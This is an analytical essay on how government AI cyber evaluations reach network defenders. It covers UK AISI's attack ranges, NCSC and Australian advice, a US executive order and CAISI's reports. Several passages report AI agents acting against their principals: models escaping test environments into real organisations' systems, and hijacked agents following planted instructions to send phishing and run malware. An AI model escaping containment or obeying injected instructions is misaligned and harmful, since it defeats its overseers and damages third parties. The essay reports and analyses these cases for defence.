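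That last result gives a security manager a reason to ask whether the company's own alarms would go off. UK AISI published it openly, but for advice on handling whatever such an exercise turns up, it referred defenders to the NCSC's guidance, "10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities". This fits the division of labour the institute describes elsewhere, in which it studies the models and the NCSC advises on what to do about them.

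### Zero Energy and the NCSC's response

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in August 2026 and resumed most of its evaluations in October. During the pause, the NCSC would have had fewer new results about the most dangerous attacks.

The next results, the most striking so far, came from Zero Energy, the range with no planted way in. This time the NCSC was involved before the test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute built a series of harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC after Mythos beat an easier one in April. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. NCSC staff therefore knew how the network's defences worked and had a professional interest in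 finding out how a model got through them. Neither account indicates whether the NCSC also watched the attacks or read the logs, which would have been a larger role than reviewing the design.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Three separate systems manage accounts and permissions for corporate staff, network administration and the research division. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to work out for themselves how to obtain the scrambled password (or "hash") of the research division's main administrator account, which would give them control of the division's Windows machines.

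GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges.

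Several conditions made the attack easier, so the result does not show that AI can now break into any company. Zorz reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and that one of the standard Windows protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. The systems lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which was a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. However, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results.

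UK AISI published all this on 1 December, and the NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news story from that afternoon, describes the post in detail. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

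For a board, the NCSC's most consequential point is probably that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, so organisations may have to reassess risks they had accepted as manageable. Suppose a company decided in 2025 to tolerate a weakness because exploiting it would take a skilled team several weeks. If a model can do comparable work overnight for a few hundred dollars, the company's reason for accepting that risk no longer holds.

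The NCSC then set out three priorities:

- Remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and for the rest install security updates "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor continuously.
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside them.
- Strengthen everything else, for example with passkeys, tested backups and rehearsals for an incident.

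The timing is good evidence that the NCSC saw the results before the public did. It's hard to believe that officials read a technical report, agreed a position on the whole country's exposure and published it within an afternoon. It's less clear how much earlier they saw the results, but GPT-6.2 Astra's tests ended on 13 November, so they could have had that model's results at most about two and a half weeks before the public. In UK AISI's post, the link on the NCSC's name accidentally leads to a draft blog post on an internal government file server, and the file's name starts with what looks like the date 23 November. Officials were probably drafting by then, but the file seems to sit in the institute's own folders, so it doesn't show that anyone at the NCSC had read it.

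### Did the findings change the advice?

A sceptic can make a decent case that they did not. In May 2025, nearly a year before the Mythos evaluation, the NCSC had already said that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience". It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged. After the evaluation, ministers recommended the same steps as for traditional threats, and the institute recommended cyber security basics.

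Similarly, in the autumn, the NCSC was evidently raising the alarm before it could have known how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. On 3 November, a week before UK AISI began testing the model, ITPro published Woollacott's (2026) *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, whose headline added that those firms "still need to sharpen up on basic security practices". In the same month, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. KBY Technologies notes that none of the December advice is new, and that the NCSC acknowledges this.

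The case for change rests on the details. Patching within hours is much harder than patching regularly, and many organisations would need new staff or automation to do it. The warning about risk analyses from 2025 makes sense only if something important has happened since. UK AISI's reporting also suggested that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and from this the NCSC concluded that open models would likely have comparable hacking skills during 2027. This forecast is the clearest example of the NCSC turning a measurement into something organisations can plan around.

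Some of the NCSC's other 2026 guidance would have made little sense a few years ago, such as its questions for organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, published around May, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a large number of software fixes that would address "decades of technical debt". It is less clear that UK AISI prompted this guidance. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws, some of them decades old, which would have been reason enough to expect many patches even if the institute had never tested the model.

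The findings seem to have changed how quickly the NCSC wants organisations to act more than what it wants them to do. That is reasonable, because a company that exposes few systems and updates them quickly is harder to attack whether the attacker is a person or a model, so there was little reason to expect new defences. Some of the December advice can't have come directly from the test. Zero Energy had no old, neglected systems, so the advice to disconnect such systems must rest on the NCSC's own knowledge of real networks and the sensible inference that a model able to break into a well-maintained network would find a neglected one easier.

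The NCSC could have written nearly all of its advice from the public summary, so the advice is a poor guide to how much the institute passed on. One possible exception is the NCSC's judgement that such attacks would likely be detectable, because UK AISI stated that its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network. NCSC analysts may have based that judgement on their experience of real intrusions or on what the models left behind in Zero Energy's logs. If they used the logs, the NCSC is receiving technical detail as well as headline findings, but the published texts don't show which they used.

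They also contain little information about whether organisations read the advice and act on it. According to the subheading of Woollacott's story, critical infrastructure organisations should use the help available and invest much more, which suggests that many have yet to do either.

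## From the US centre to security agencies, and the halt on its public reports

In the US, officials from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, so some of them learn what a model can do by watching it work. The public record shows no equally direct route for the NCSC. Two changes in June 2026 made the American findings harder for outsiders to follow. An executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new, classified set of cyber tests, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models.

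### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from November 2024, lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's central office for AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
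- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

Taskforce members contribute their own experts and equipment, help design new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They work on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, and critical infrastructure. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, but NIST's update didn't name the new ones.

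NIH is the only health body among the taskforce's founders, and it funds and conducts medical research but doesn't run the response to an outbreak. The founders also don't include the Treasury, which leads on security for banks, or the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on it for water, though either may have joined since. Of the named members, CISA has the clearest responsibility for helping infrastructure operators, so a finding that reaches a utility through the taskforce most likely goes through CISA.

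The best evidence that findings are meant to be passed on is a slide from a presentation that NIST (2026) gave its advisory committee in March 2026. It lists three goals for the taskforce, and the third is to "distribute findings to key partners in the [US government] national security community". UK AISI's list of recipients is similar, but the American goal adds that the partners should use the findings in their own work. The slide doesn't record which findings CAISI has distributed, to whom, or how long it took. The "national security community" is also much smaller than the group who would have to deal with an attack, and it doesn't normally include county hospitals.

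The terms of CAISI's agreements with developers are rarely disclosed, but the same presentation describes the memoranda of understanding as providing for confidential sharing of evaluation results to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods. Those purposes don't include warning third parties. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one line of a slide and NIST announced renegotiated agreements in early May. But if the actual terms are similar, an official who wanted to send a result to power companies would need to find permission elsewhere.

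Taking part in a test avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a CISA analyst spends a week helping to test an unreleased model and watches it combine two minor flaws to take over a server. The analyst would learn which defences held and which didn't without anyone writing a report. CISA could then look for the same pattern in real incidents or press for faster patching of that kind of flaw. But the analyst would still have no authority to tell a utility what happened, because the developer's confidentiality terms presumably apply to everyone involved in the test. Operators might therefore still know nothing about the problem, even if CISA had learned a great deal.

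We don't know how often this happens. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government "may participate" and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, but it didn't say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations included them. This feedback is also mostly information going from the agencies to CAISI, rather than from CAISI to the agencies.

Classified testing adds a second barrier. Whatever the developer has agreed to, an official must declassify or rewrite a result before operators without clearances can see it. The secret part may well be the test question, such as a technique an intelligence agency has seen a hostile group use, while the answer is harmless. Someone could then write "models can now do this kind of attack" without revealing the question, but that person needs the clearance, authority and time to do it.

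### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The system works roughly as follows:

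1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements.
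4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access to the model. One purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

The nondisclosure terms in the third step are clearly meant to protect the developer's model. The order leaves open whether they also cover what officials learn by testing it, and CAISI's agreements have the same ambiguity.

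The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts generally describe them as a period before public release. If officials follow the text, trusted partners could have the model for a further period before the public does. This would be very valuable to a bank on the list, which could use the model to look for security flaws in its own systems. But the order doesn't provide for giving the bank the government's test results. A utility that isn't on the list would get neither the model nor the results from this part of the order.

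Under section 3(a), the agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The clause doesn't mention infrastructure operators, so it doesn't require anyone to send an assessment to a power company, and an official who wants to send one can't cite the clause for support.

The clause doesn't necessarily forbid giving operators the results, because it isn't worded as a complete list of recipients. CISA helps to run the benchmark and already advises operators, so it could use what it learns in its ordinary guidance. "Researchers" is undefined and might include a security firm that protects utilities. Section 2 of the order also covers getting security tools and software patches to operators, including rural hospitals and community banks. The drafters evidently had operators in mind, but seem to have planned to give them fixes rather than findings. That's a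 sensible priority, since a small hospital can do more with a patch than with a benchmark score. It works less well when the finding is that attackers have become much faster, because no patch addresses that, and the hospital may need to spend money on monitoring or separating its networks.

There is some disagreement about who decides what to share. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd read the order as leaving this to the NSA director. The order lets the director decide whether a model is covered, but it mentions sharing as part of a task assigned to all three agencies. On that reading, CISA also has a say, which matters because CISA works with operators far more than the NSA does.

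### The reported halt

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the Journal's story in detail. The story relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The reason given was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

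The sources expected CAISI to go on testing models and working with other agencies. If they were right, CAISI could still share its findings with the NSA and CISA after the halt, but not with the public. According to people familiar with the matter, some officials also believed that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

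In the letter, Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported a role for the NSA and accepted that some of the risks were serious. The senator argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

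Representative Ro Khanna wrote a more hostile letter in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked the reports, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September.

A water utility that has no plans to use DeepSeek still has to worry about attackers who do. Neither letter discusses what that utility loses when the reports stop, which is the argument that matters most to sector defenders. Budd comes closer, since a company choosing a model needs to know about its flaws.

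### Secrecy and the defender without a clearance

There is a good case for keeping much of this secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks of offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. A realistic benchmark might also include software flaws that the government knows about but the maker hasn't yet fixed. A criminal group could use scores broken down by task to choose a model for each job. The timing in June was also awkward, because Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in the same week as the Journal's story. Pausing publication for a few weeks while officials worked out the new rules was defensible.

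However, these arguments are mostly about tasks, methods and detailed scores, and are much weaker for a broad conclusion such as "a model now on sale can take over a poorly maintained company network". Once a model is on sale, attackers can find this out by trying it, and UK AISI's runs on Zero Energy typically cost less than $200 in model usage. A rural hospital with two IT staff can't run a cyber range to find out for itself. Withholding the conclusion therefore does the hospital a fair amount of harm while hardly hindering capable attackers. Some less capable criminals might get the idea from a government report, but by then they could probably have got it from the developer's marketing.

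Secrecy makes more sense for an unreleased model. Attackers can't yet try it, and a report that names it may encourage someone to steal it. But a warning before release would also give defenders the most time, which is a reason to send them at least a short notice without the developer's name or the method.

The hospital wouldn't lose much if someone with a clearance reliably turned classified results into plain advice. CISA is the obvious candidate and may still be doing this work, but with fewer people. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

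Even good advice is less persuasive when nobody can see the evidence for it. A British security manager who wants money for faster patching can show the board the NCSC's December post and the UK AISI test behind it. An American manager whose alert is based on a classified benchmark can show only the alert, and may not know that there was a test.

### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, noted that the White House hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it would use or how it would share the results. The next day, the White House presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It had no plans to publish the text,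 Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Most of what we know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though one source said that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and the government would keep them in high-security environments and log access in detail. These measures are sensible protection against theft, but they may also make participating officials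 more cautious about discussing what they saw.

The framework leaves out open-weight models for now. Officials told companies that they were considering adding these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The omission matters to defenders because attackers can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

CAISI's role in the framework is unclear. Nolan's sources expected a mixture of administration officials to run the reviews, rather than a single agency. CAISI's staff are the government's most experienced testers of frontier models, so it would be odd to leave them out, and they may well be doing much of the work. But the order gives Commerce only a right to be consulted, and the public accounts of the framework don't describe a task for CAISI. They also don't specify whether results from the classified benchmark go to the whole TRAINS Taskforce or only to the three agencies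 in charge. The NSA and CISA belong to both groups, so they should see the results either way, but NIH belongs only to the taskforce and might not.

Where testing happens affects what can be made public. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, has argued that it belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. CAISI is a civilian agency and does keep secrets, but its work is unclassified by default, so it can publish a conclusion without first asking an intelligence agency to declassify it.

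### CAISI's changes of leadership

CAISI had no settled leader during this period. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall too.

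Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became acting director of CAISI. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but Khanna was still complaining about the vacancy in mid-August, and it's unclear whether anyone has filled it since.

Raman's double role had one possible advantage. The June order required the agencies building the framework to consult Commerce through the director of NIST. For about the last two weeks of that work, the director was also running CAISI, so the centre's experience had a direct way into the discussions. But Raman also had a whole standards agency to run, and an acting director is probably in a weak position to argue with the White House about publishing a report.

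### What CAISI has published since

The halt didn't stop CAISI's public reports for long, or perhaps it never covered all of them. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI judged that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. Hacking and biology were the subjects that had reportedly prompted the halt, so concern about them evidently didn't rule out every publication.

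Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI's other publications up to December were about methods and practices, including the October guidance described below. In November it published a draft on measuring "uplift" (how much AI improves people's performance at a task), with comments open until February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which may improve future tests but doesn't report what any particular model can do.

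The July reports may have appeared despite the halt because officials had lifted it, applied it only to American models, or approved the Chinese assessments one at a time. A halt limited to American models would fit the administration's AI Action Plan, under which CAISI is to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. But CAISI's March presentation suggests that its public reports on named models were already mainly about DeepSeek, in which case such a halt would have changed little that outsiders could see. Khanna's complaint about propaganda findings suggests a narrower change in what the reports cover, and the published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment contains no such findings. The hacking findings that remained were more useful to a hospital or a power company.

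American defenders can therefore read their government's view of some Chinese models that anyone can download, but I know of no comparable CAISI report since June on a leading American model. UK AISI has published results on OpenAI's newest models, so an American utility may learn more about them from the British government than from its own.

### The October guidance

In October CAISI published guidance with the NSA and CISA, so it was still working with the agencies in charge of the classified benchmark. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. It followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent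 testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

The guidance is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises them to restrict the agents' network access, test controls before relying on them, and build ways to shut an agent down quickly. It also recommends a way for outsiders to report incidents, and its last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These measures could eventually help a company whose systems an escaped agent has entered, but only if the developer follows the voluntary advice. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

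The NSA described a wider audience in its press release, calling the document "particularly crucial" for network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries and for people who protect military and defence contractors' systems. Anyone may share it without restriction. One of its instructions is to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. It would be sensible for a water company to make the same assumption about its own network, but the company needs advice on keeping out other people's agents, and the guidance is about how an AI company can contain its own.

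## What the public summaries tell a defender

Most defenders never take part in a test or see a classified benchmark, so they directly receive only what the institutes and developers publish. UK AISI's April 2026 summary on Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because it was short and careful, ministers and at least one foreign agency relied on it, and one of its main results was out of date within weeks.

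### The April summary

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a particular skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

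To test that, UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves scanning the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering software.

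Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is still more than half of the attack. An intruder who got that far in a real company could already have done a lot of damage.

UK AISI said the range was easy because the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which probably lowered the results, since the model was still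 improving when it reached that limit.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. Industrial sites use both ordinary office computing (IT) and the operational technology (OT) that controls physical equipment. The model got stuck in the IT sections, and UK AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking OT.

### What a network defender can use

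The most useful detail is probably that the model started inside the network, so the test covers what happens after an attacker has stolen a password or an employee has opened a malicious attachment. This supports spending money on limiting an intruder's movements, for example by restricting administrator accounts. A security manager can also compare their company's network with the target UK AISI described. The result applies fairly directly if nobody watches the alarms at night and some servers haven't been updated for a year.

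UK AISI's own advice kept to the cyber security basics and didn't list the weaknesses built into the range. Anthropic's system card, the long document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, came closer by describing ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. A small IT department could start checking for those immediately.

However, the April post leaves out several things that a defender would want to know:

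- Why the failed attempts failed. A chart marks the main milestones, so readers can see roughly how far the models got, but not what stopped them.
- How long an attempt took or what it cost. UK AISI published both figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.
- What the attack would have looked like in the victim's logs, and which alarms it would have triggered.
- Which defence to buy first. The range lacked active defenders and defensive tools altogether, so the test can't show which of them would have helped most.

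The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold some of this, but a weaker reason to withhold the cost of a run or a list of common alarms. UK AISI had nothing to withhold on the last item because it hadn't yet run the test, though it planned to build ranges with monitoring and incident response.

### How Australia's cyber agency read it

On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises Australian organisations on cyber security, published a notice about what it had learned since the model's announcement. ASD (2026) relied heavily on UK AISI's results and reported many of them accurately. It noted that the model had completed the 32-step attack only on some runs, that the ranges lacked active defenders, and that the model kept improving with a bigger budget. From the last finding it inferred that attackers' abilities would increasingly depend on computing power and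 time.

The notice was wrong about Cooling Tower, or at least went beyond the published evidence. According to ASD, when a test introduced more complex or segmented networks, particularly between IT and OT, the model "frequently failed to progress and required additional prompted guidance". ASD took this as a sign that existing defences still slow AI-assisted attacks when properly implemented.

UK AISI had warned against roughly this reading. If the model got stuck in the IT sections, the test provides little evidence about whether it could cross into the industrial side or what it would do there. ASD could still be partly right if the obstacle was a barrier between two parts of the network, but UK AISI's post doesn't identify the obstacle. The Last Ones also has several subnetworks, and the model got through all of them three times. A range without defensive tools can't show that such tools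 work.

The phrase about "additional prompted guidance" is odd because it suggests that someone helped the model. Neither UK AISI's post nor the section of Anthropic's system card on external cyber tests mentions such help, and ASD named no other source for it. The detail may have come from UK AISI's longer paper on the ranges, from another tester or from a private briefing, since ASD said it was following frontier AI in close consultation with its Five Eyes partners. If there was a briefing, the information was passed on to an allied agency with almost no public record. Outsiders can't tell where the detail came from, so it would be unfair to say that ASD made it up.

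Anthropic had already left out the caveat that the model's trouble was in the IT sections of the industrial range. It wrote in its system card that the model was "unable to solve" the range, and treated this as a limit on how much the model had improved. The caveat was short enough for The Decoder to include in a news story in April.

The mistake, if it was one, probably did little harm to ASD's recommendations. They included patching promptly, exposing fewer systems, restricting an intruder's movement and rehearsing for an incident, which make sense either way. The notice also warned organisations not to assume that hostile groups would trail the best models by many months. The greater danger is that a power company with separate office and control networks could read the notice, decide that it already had the defence that worked, and spend its money elsewhere.

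### The May update

In May, UK AISI reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had also given this version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, so outside companies were using a model with these abilities.

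The basis for ASD's reassurance therefore lasted a few weeks at most. The notice gives 30 April as its last update, so ASD doesn't seem to have revised it since. Anyone who read only UK AISI's April post would have been equally out of date. UK AISI pointed out that a notable jump in ability doesn't always need a new model release, so defenders can't rely on a new product name to tell them when to check again. A warning about what a model can't do should state the version tested and a date for the next check.

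Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold, so the May result doesn't prove that AI can shut down a real power station either. A real plant may have staff watching the equipment, and an attacker would first have to get in. But the result removes the main published reason for thinking that Mythos Preview was weak at industrial attacks.

### How fast the ability grows

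UK AISI's estimates of the pace of progress could help defenders judge how soon a result will be out of date. They are based on "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates a model's time horizon by running the model on all the tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. UK AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date.

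UK AISI's revision of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 matters a lot to a company that reviews its cyber risks once a year. Between reviews, task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, if it doubles every eight months, and by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because few of its test tasks were still hard for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

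The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar 4.2 months for software tasks in general. But few human experts have tried the longest tasks, and UK AISI doesn't present its curve as a forecast. A model that can do a task six times as long is also not necessarily six times as dangerous to a hospital. I would use the estimate for little more than deciding how often to revisit a risk assessment.

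### Other ways to publish a test

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out four months before the Mythos post, which covers a single model. In the report, UK AISI pooled its results and left out the names of models and companies, because it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. This format is reasonable for a minister or a company board deciding how much to spend on security over several years.

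UK AISI's public summary is less helpful for choosing a product because it doesn't name the models. A bank deciding which model to build into its services would want to know which one had the safeguards that took 40 times as much expert effort to break. Leaving the names out probably makes it easier for developers to cooperate, though UK AISI didn't give that as its reason.

The report also went out of date quickly. It stated that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. In one range with nine flags, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three flags but seldom captured the other two. This may have been The Last Ones, which has nine milestones, though the report doesn't name the range. UK AISI did warn that it might be underestimating the models' abilities. In one experiment, two weeks spent improving a model's tools and instructions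 raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points.

Posts about single models are more useful to a security team because they connect a date, a named model and a result, and they are more useful still when read together. UK AISI's next post, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reported that a second model had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI took this as evidence that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. This probably matters more to defenders than GPT-5.5's exact score, since it supports RUSI's view that such abilities would spread beyond Mythos. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also names open-weight models and compares each with the closed models that performed similarly.

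CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain more benchmarks and more about method:

| Published | Model | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including security, cost and political bias |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship and adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks and cost |
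| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, agent hijacking and safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Hacking |

Much of the information in the public summaries is for people who might use the model being evaluated. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, for example, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. A company about to give such an agent access to its email could act on this finding immediately.

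Independent testing can also correct a developer's claims about its own model. DeepSeek reported results for V4 Pro that were roughly level with those of American models that were two months old. CAISI tested the model on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI reached that figure with item response theory, a method originally developed for testing people. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's point scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high. The method is sound for ranking models,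 but the scores are of little use to a hospital.

Some of the individual benchmarks are more informative than the overall ranking. In one test from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, a model gets an old version of the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and the patch for a flaw in it, and must build a working attack. An attacker is in much the same position on the day a software maker releases an update. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI presents these scores as measures of capability, but they are also a reason to install browser updates quickly. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to help in 10 of these attack-building tasks, so a defender shouldn't count on its refusals.

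In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic summarised tests by unnamed external partners, though the ranges it described are almost certainly UK AISI's. Anthropic said the corporate attack would take an expert over 10 hours, while UK AISI estimated 20. These figures don't strictly conflict, but a reader comparing the two documents might think they described different tests.

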